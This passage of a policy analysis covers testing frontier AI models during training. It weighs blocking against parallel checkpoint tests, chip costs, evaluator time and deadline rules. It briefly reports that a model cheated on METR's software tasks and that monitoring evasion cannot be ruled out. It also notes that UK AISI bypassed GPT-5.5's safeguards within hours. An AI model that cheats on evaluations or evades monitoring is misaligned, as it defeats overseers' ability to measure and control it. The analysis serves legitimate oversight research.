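|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Certified Safe* (proposal) | Board of a federal agency | Before and during training, and before any use | Checkpoint scores compared with forecasts | Sites and records, then the finished model | None for the agency | Lateness delays the start or the use; the board can pause a run that departs from its forecast |
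| Shavit's checks (proposal) | A verifier, on honesty only | Throughout training | Traces from chips and repeated stretches of training | Sampled chips, checkpoints and data | None | A mismatch is evidence of cheating |
| Companies' 2023–24 schedules (voluntary, since replaced) | Developer | Each two- to sixfold rise in effective compute | The company's own tests | None required | Three months at Anthropic | The developer pauses or takes other steps |
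| EU Code (voluntary, linked to a law) | Developer | At points it chooses, and before release | Light tests, then a full assessment | For full assessments | 20 business days recommended | The developer must reduce unacceptable risks before proceeding |
| Executive Order 14409 (in force, voluntary) | Developer, under government pressure | Before trusted partners get the model | Government hacking tests | The model | Up to 30 days | No rule |
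| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Secretary of Commerce | When a catastrophic risk is imminent | Reports from developers and assessors | Records, staff and systems | 45 days for a provisional order | The order lapses unless a final one replaces it |
| Apollo Research's assessments (proposal) | Developer | During and after post-training | Checkpoints, training data and intervention logs | By agreement | None | No effect on the run |
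| OpenAI's safety cases (voluntary) | Company leaders | Before reinforcement learning, and after alerts | Safety case, dissent and monitoring | Auditors without a veto | 30 minutes to dismiss a serious alert | Training pauses |
| Embedded evaluators (voluntary) | Developer | Continuously at Anthropic, for limited projects at OpenAI | Internal records, and checkpoints at OpenAI | Employee-level at Anthropic, selected at OpenAI | None for the run | Evaluators can warn the company and may publish |

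At present, only the developer can both examine a checkpoint and stop the run. METR and Apollo can query checkpoints at OpenAI but cannot halt training there. Under the House bill, the Secretary of Commerce could halt training, but developers would not have to hand over checkpoints at set times. *Certified Safe* proposes the only design that would give an outside body both the results of checkpoint tests and the power to act on them, though the developer would normally run the tests.

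OpenAI expects training to pause if staff cannot dismiss a serious alert in time, whereas in the other schemes a run that has started continues until somebody intervenes.

Some developers already hold back their own models for testing. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra describes "a blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use". An outside authority could impose a similar wait during training, but the delay would depend on how long the tests took and whether the run had to stop for them.

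### A 100-day run with three tests

Suppose a run needs 100 days of training and an authority requires tests of the checkpoints from days 25, 50 and 75. Each test lasts 28 days, roughly the 20 business days that the EU's Code recommends for a full evaluation.

If training stops for each test, the three tests add 84 days, and the run ends on day 184. This assumes the model passes every test. A failure would add the time needed to correct the model and perhaps test it again.

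If training continues during the tests and the model passes them all, the run still ends on day 100. The results arrive on days 53, 78 and 103. Each of the first two comes three days after the next checkpoint, so the evaluators have to begin one test before they have finished the previous one. The third comes three days after training ends, so staff would start work three days late if they had to wait for it before using the model.

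If a parallel test fails, the developer may have to discard training it has already done. Suppose each test has a 10% chance of failing, and after a failure the developer returns to the tested checkpoint and loses 28 days of training. The expected loss is then 0.1 × 28 = 2.8 days per test, or 8.4 days for all three. If each corrected checkpoint needs another test with the same chance of failure, the expected loss rises to about 3.1 days per original test.

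More generally, if the chance of failure is *p*, a blocking test delays the run by 28 days and a parallel test delays it by an expected 28*p* days. The parallel test therefore has the shorter expected delay unless failure is certain. A blocking test lets the authority prevent 28 days of training on an untested model. With a 10% chance of failure, this adds about 25 days of expected delay per test compared with a parallel test.

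Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much the model could change while the evaluators work. When the first result arrives on day 53, the model has been trained with more than twice the compute of the checkpoint they tested. By day 78, it has had about 1.6 times the compute of the day 50 checkpoint. The test would need a safety margin wide enough to cover such an increase in compute.

The authority could also use different types of test at different checkpoints. If the model is far from any dangerous level on days 25 and 50, parallel tests may be enough on those days, with a blocking test on day 75. This would add 28 days to the run, plus an expected 5.6 days for possible failures in the earlier tests. If an early test gave a warning, the authority could make the next one blocking.

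### What idle chips cost

If renting an AI chip costs $2 an hour, a cluster of 100,000 chips costs $4.8 million a day. If the cluster stands idle during testing, one 28-day test costs about $134 million and three cost about $403 million, or about $605 million at $3 an hour. With parallel tests, the expected loss of 8.4 days costs about $40 million at the $2 price.

These figures for blocking tests are too high if the developer can use the chips for something else while it waits, such as answering customers' requests, training smaller models or running the evaluation itself. It pays the rent either way, so it loses only the difference in value between the paused training and this other work. If the other work were worth three-quarters of the rental price, the loss would fall to $1.2 million a day, or about $101 million over 84 days.

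A developer can reassign a large cluster more easily when it knows the test dates in advance, because it can schedule other jobs for those weeks. An unexpected order gives it less time to prepare. A security problem may affect the other jobs too. When OpenAI paused in September, for example, it stopped both training and evaluating its most capable models.

The rental price also leaves out the cost of releasing the finished model later. A delay could cost a developer far more in lost sales than in idle chips, particularly if a competitor releases a better model first.

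### A review compared with a model's lead

The median model to lead Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, has stayed at the top for about seven weeks. A 30-day review, the longest Executive Order 14409 provides for, would take up about 61% of that time. The 45 days in the blocked AI Safety Board bill would take up about 92%.

If competitors kept to their own schedules, a 30-day review would cut the median model's lead from 49 days to 19, and a 45-day review would cut it to four. Half of the models had leads shorter than 49 days, and some of those would never lead at all. Three blocking tests during training would add 84 days of delay, nearly twice as much as the 45-day review.

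This comparison probably overstates the commercial damage. A model can still sell well after it loses first place, and its replacement may come from the same company. Marketing, customer trials and work on safeguards can also continue during a review. But the comparison explains why companies argue over a few weeks that would seem trivial when approving a drug or an aircraft.

### How long evaluators have had

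*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, lists public statements about how long outsiders had to test new models. An AI model compiled the list and miclchen spot-checked it, so it may contain errors. It also covers only cases where somebody disclosed the testing time.

| Model and release date | Evaluator | Reported time |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
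| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks of testing, with access four weeks before release |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
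| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

In this table, only METR's access to GPT-5 began at least 20 business days before release. Testing time has not increased steadily. METR's time with OpenAI's models grew from six days to three weeks in less than a year, but UK AISI had less time with Claude Opus 4.6 than with the version released ten weeks earlier.

Outsiders sometimes start testing a model well before it is finished. According to miclchen, testers began using versions of GPT-4o from different stages of training about two and a half months before its release in May 2024. OpenAI did not say how long each tester had. SecureBio tested two unfinished versions of GPT-5.5.

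Short access can make a model look less capable than it is. METR said it had tested o3 in "a relatively short time" and only with simple agent scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task. It expected more effort to elicit the model's abilities to raise the scores, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR also could not confidently set an upper limit on o1-preview's abilities, though lack of time may not have been the only reason.

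Apollo decided not to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time to develop. It received one checkpoint on 24 January and another on 26 January, ten days before release. The second checkpoint may have been closer to the final model, but it made the version Apollo had just started to examine out of date.

Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators given one to three weeks can often find only obvious weaknesses. They can use existing benchmarks and try basic prompts, but usually lack the time to design new tests, build software around the model or repeat a test that failed for technical reasons. With more time, evaluators can also correct results that make a model look more dangerous than it is, which may spare the developer unnecessary restrictions.

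Evaluators also need time to check the developer's fixes for the problems they report. UK AISI found a way round all of GPT-5.5's safeguards after six hours of expert attacks. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it fixed the problem, but that UK AISI could not verify the final safeguards. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described a cycle of tests, fixes and more tests. A 28-day testing schedule with no time for a retest would leave out part of this cycle.

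More time for testing would not solve every problem. METR (2026) estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete software tasks about 11 hours long half the time if attempts in which the model cheated counted as failures, and tasks more than 270 hours long if they counted as successes. METR did not consider any of its estimates robust. It also said that tests before release could not establish whether future models were learning to evade monitoring, because that would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

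Evaluators may also run short of time more often than their published statements suggest, because some companies restrict what evaluators can publish. OpenAI had the power to block conclusions that relied on private information in METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol, though METR said the company's review did not change its conclusions or tone.

### Short tests first

Reserving long tests for models that show warning signs can reduce delay. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) describes three tiers of testing. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks including quality checks and a report. If they suggest an important increase in ability, experts spend another one to two weeks trying to draw out the model's full capabilities. Very thorough tests, which can include studies of how much the model helps people perform dangerous tasks, take several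 weeks.

Suppose the 100-day run stops for ten days of screening at each checkpoint, and one screening in five leads to a further 28-day stop. The expected delay is 10 + 0.2 × 28 = 15.6 days per checkpoint, or about 47 days in total, compared with 84 if every checkpoint gets the long test. The saving would be larger if the authority acted on preliminary results before the full report was ready.

A quick test could miss a dangerous checkpoint. If screening detected four out of five dangerous checkpoints, training would continue past the fifth without a thorough test. The AI Security Institute considers it an open question how well quick tests predict the results of longer ones. It calls the three tiers its "ideal end state", so a licensing authority could not yet rely on them as an established method.

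A safer combination would pause training for a short screening, then resume it while the long test continued. With five-day screenings, the run would take 115 days if the model passed. Each long test would still finish 28 days after the developer saved the checkpoint, but the five-day pause would make checkpoints 30 days apart. The authority would therefore have each of the first two results two days before the next test began. At the assumed rental price, leaving the chips idle for the 15 days of screening would cost at most $72 million.

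### Preparing before the checkpoint

Evaluators can do much of their work while a model is still being trained, including agreeing on the tests, installing software and settling questions about confidentiality. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, says in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that outside reviews of test designs are most valuable early, while the developer can still improve the designs. Charnock and colleagues suggest that common standards would also reduce the time evaluators and companies spend negotiating access.

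Earlier assessments can shorten later ones. When METR evaluated GPT-5, it considered whether small further improvements to the model could be dangerous. It said developers would ideally make such assessments before or during training and tailor them to their plans. Three months later, METR used its GPT-5 conclusions to help judge GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It found no changes to the design, training incentives or available tools that would greatly affect the risks it was studying. This evaluation took two weeks, compared with three for GPT-5.

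This works best for small improvements, because a new training method could make the earlier conclusions unreliable, and evaluators would need to know about the method to notice. A developer that kept the method secret might get its model tested faster, but with less trustworthy results.

Regular assessments of a whole company could also ease the time pressure on individual launches. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined the risks from AI agents used inside the companies. In a progress report that June, METR (2026) said that periodic assessments looked much more promising for misalignment risks than assessments tied to the release of one model. Evaluators could learn how a company's systems worked without a launch deadline. But an authority would still need tests during training, because a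 whole run could start and finish between two assessments.

### Reserving compute and staff

Evaluators also lose time when they have too little computing power. Reserving 1% of the illustrative cluster for them would provide 1,000 chips. At $2 an hour each, the chips would cost $48,000 a day, or $4.8 million over the 100 days of training. Leaving the full cluster idle for one day costs the same amount, so the reserve would pay for itself if it shortened the blocking tests by more than a day in total.

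Deeper access to the model can have a similar effect. An evaluator who sees only the model's answers may need to ask the same question many times to estimate how often the answer is dangerous. The evaluator can estimate this more directly by seeing the probabilities that the model assigns to possible words. Charnock and colleagues also recommend that the company appoint a person to coordinate the evaluation.

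More computing power cannot make up for a shortage of experts. The Frontier Model Forum says that attacking safeguards manually takes a lot of time, and that few people both know a dangerous field and are skilled at drawing out a model's abilities. Repeating a company's tests can also be expensive. The forum says evaluators more often repeat tests whose results are surprising, important for safety or close to a danger threshold. This saves time but may miss errors in results that looked normal.

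### When the authority misses its deadline

A deadline can limit delay only if the law specifies what happens when the authority misses it. Suppose training stops for each test, and one test in five takes 15 days longer than its 28-day limit. If a missed deadline counts as approval, the developer never waits more than 28 days per test. But training then continues past one checkpoint in five without a completed test, and in a run with three tests there is about a 49% chance that this happens at least once.

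If a missed deadline counts as refusal, training never continues past a checkpoint without a test result. Late tests then add an average of three days per checkpoint, or nine days over the run, which would cost about $43 million in idle chips at the assumed price. The developer pays this even when the authority caused the delay and the model was safe.

When tests run in parallel with training, a missed deadline has a different effect because training is still under way. The run would continue if the authority's silence counted as approval and stop if it counted as refusal. A stop could leave the developer little time to find other work for the chips, so the authority should have to warn the developer as soon as it expects to be late.

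Each rule can also reward bad behaviour. When silence means approval, a developer may gain by giving evaluators access slowly or answering their questions late. OpenAI's June blueprint would allow release if the government's evaluator ran late because of "bandwidth, hardware, personnel, or other constraints", as quoted by Khan. "Other constraints" could include a delay the developer had caused. When silence means refusal, officials have less reason to hurry.

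A law could reduce the first problem by starting the clock only when the evaluators had working access, and pausing it while they waited for the developer. If it also allowed the limited extension that Khan suggests, 15 extra days would be enough for every late test in the example. Some real tests would take longer, so lawmakers would still have to decide whether an unfinished test led to approval or refusal when the extension ended.

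That choice could depend on what the evaluators already knew. If screening had found no warning signs and the model was in a secure data centre, letting training continue might be reasonable, since the authority could still stop it later. If screening had found a possible danger, the run should wait. Approval by default is hardest to justify when the next step is to publish the weights, because nobody could reliably withdraw them.

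### Competition between developers

The main argument against these delays is that a cautious developer could lose to a less cautious one. Suppose company A starts the 100-day run 40 days before company B starts an identical one. Without tests, A finishes 40 days ahead. If only A has to stop for the three tests, it finishes on day 184, and B finishes on day 140, which puts A 44 days behind B. The public may gain little if B's model is just as dangerous and nobody has tested it.

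If the same rule applies to both companies, B finishes on day 224 and A keeps its 40-day lead. This is the usual reply to the competition argument, and it is convincing for two developers under the same authority.

The reply is weaker when the authority cannot treat companies equally. If it has enough staff for only one test at a time, the second company has to wait. An established developer may get a short review because evaluators know its earlier models, while a newcomer gets the full 28 days. In her comments on OpenAI's blueprint, Khan compares audits and tests before release to a tollbooth for start-ups trying to reach the frontier. The burden on start-ups would depend partly on where the law set its threshold and who paid for the tests.

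Developers outside the authority's jurisdiction are a harder problem. A foreign competitor could train without stopping and gain up to 84 days on a company that faced three blocking tests. Binding both companies would take an international agreement that each country could verify.

Parallel tests would make this problem much smaller, because the expected loss in the example is 8.4 days. The competition argument is therefore a much stronger objection to stopping every run than to testing every run. It is weakest against testing at early checkpoints, where a parallel test may provide useful information without letting a model near a dangerous level train untested.

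Common rules could also help evaluators get more time. NPR reports that evaluators are in a weak position without such rules. A company that gives them four weeks may fall behind one that gives them three days. If the law set the same minimum for both, neither would gain an advantage by offering less time.
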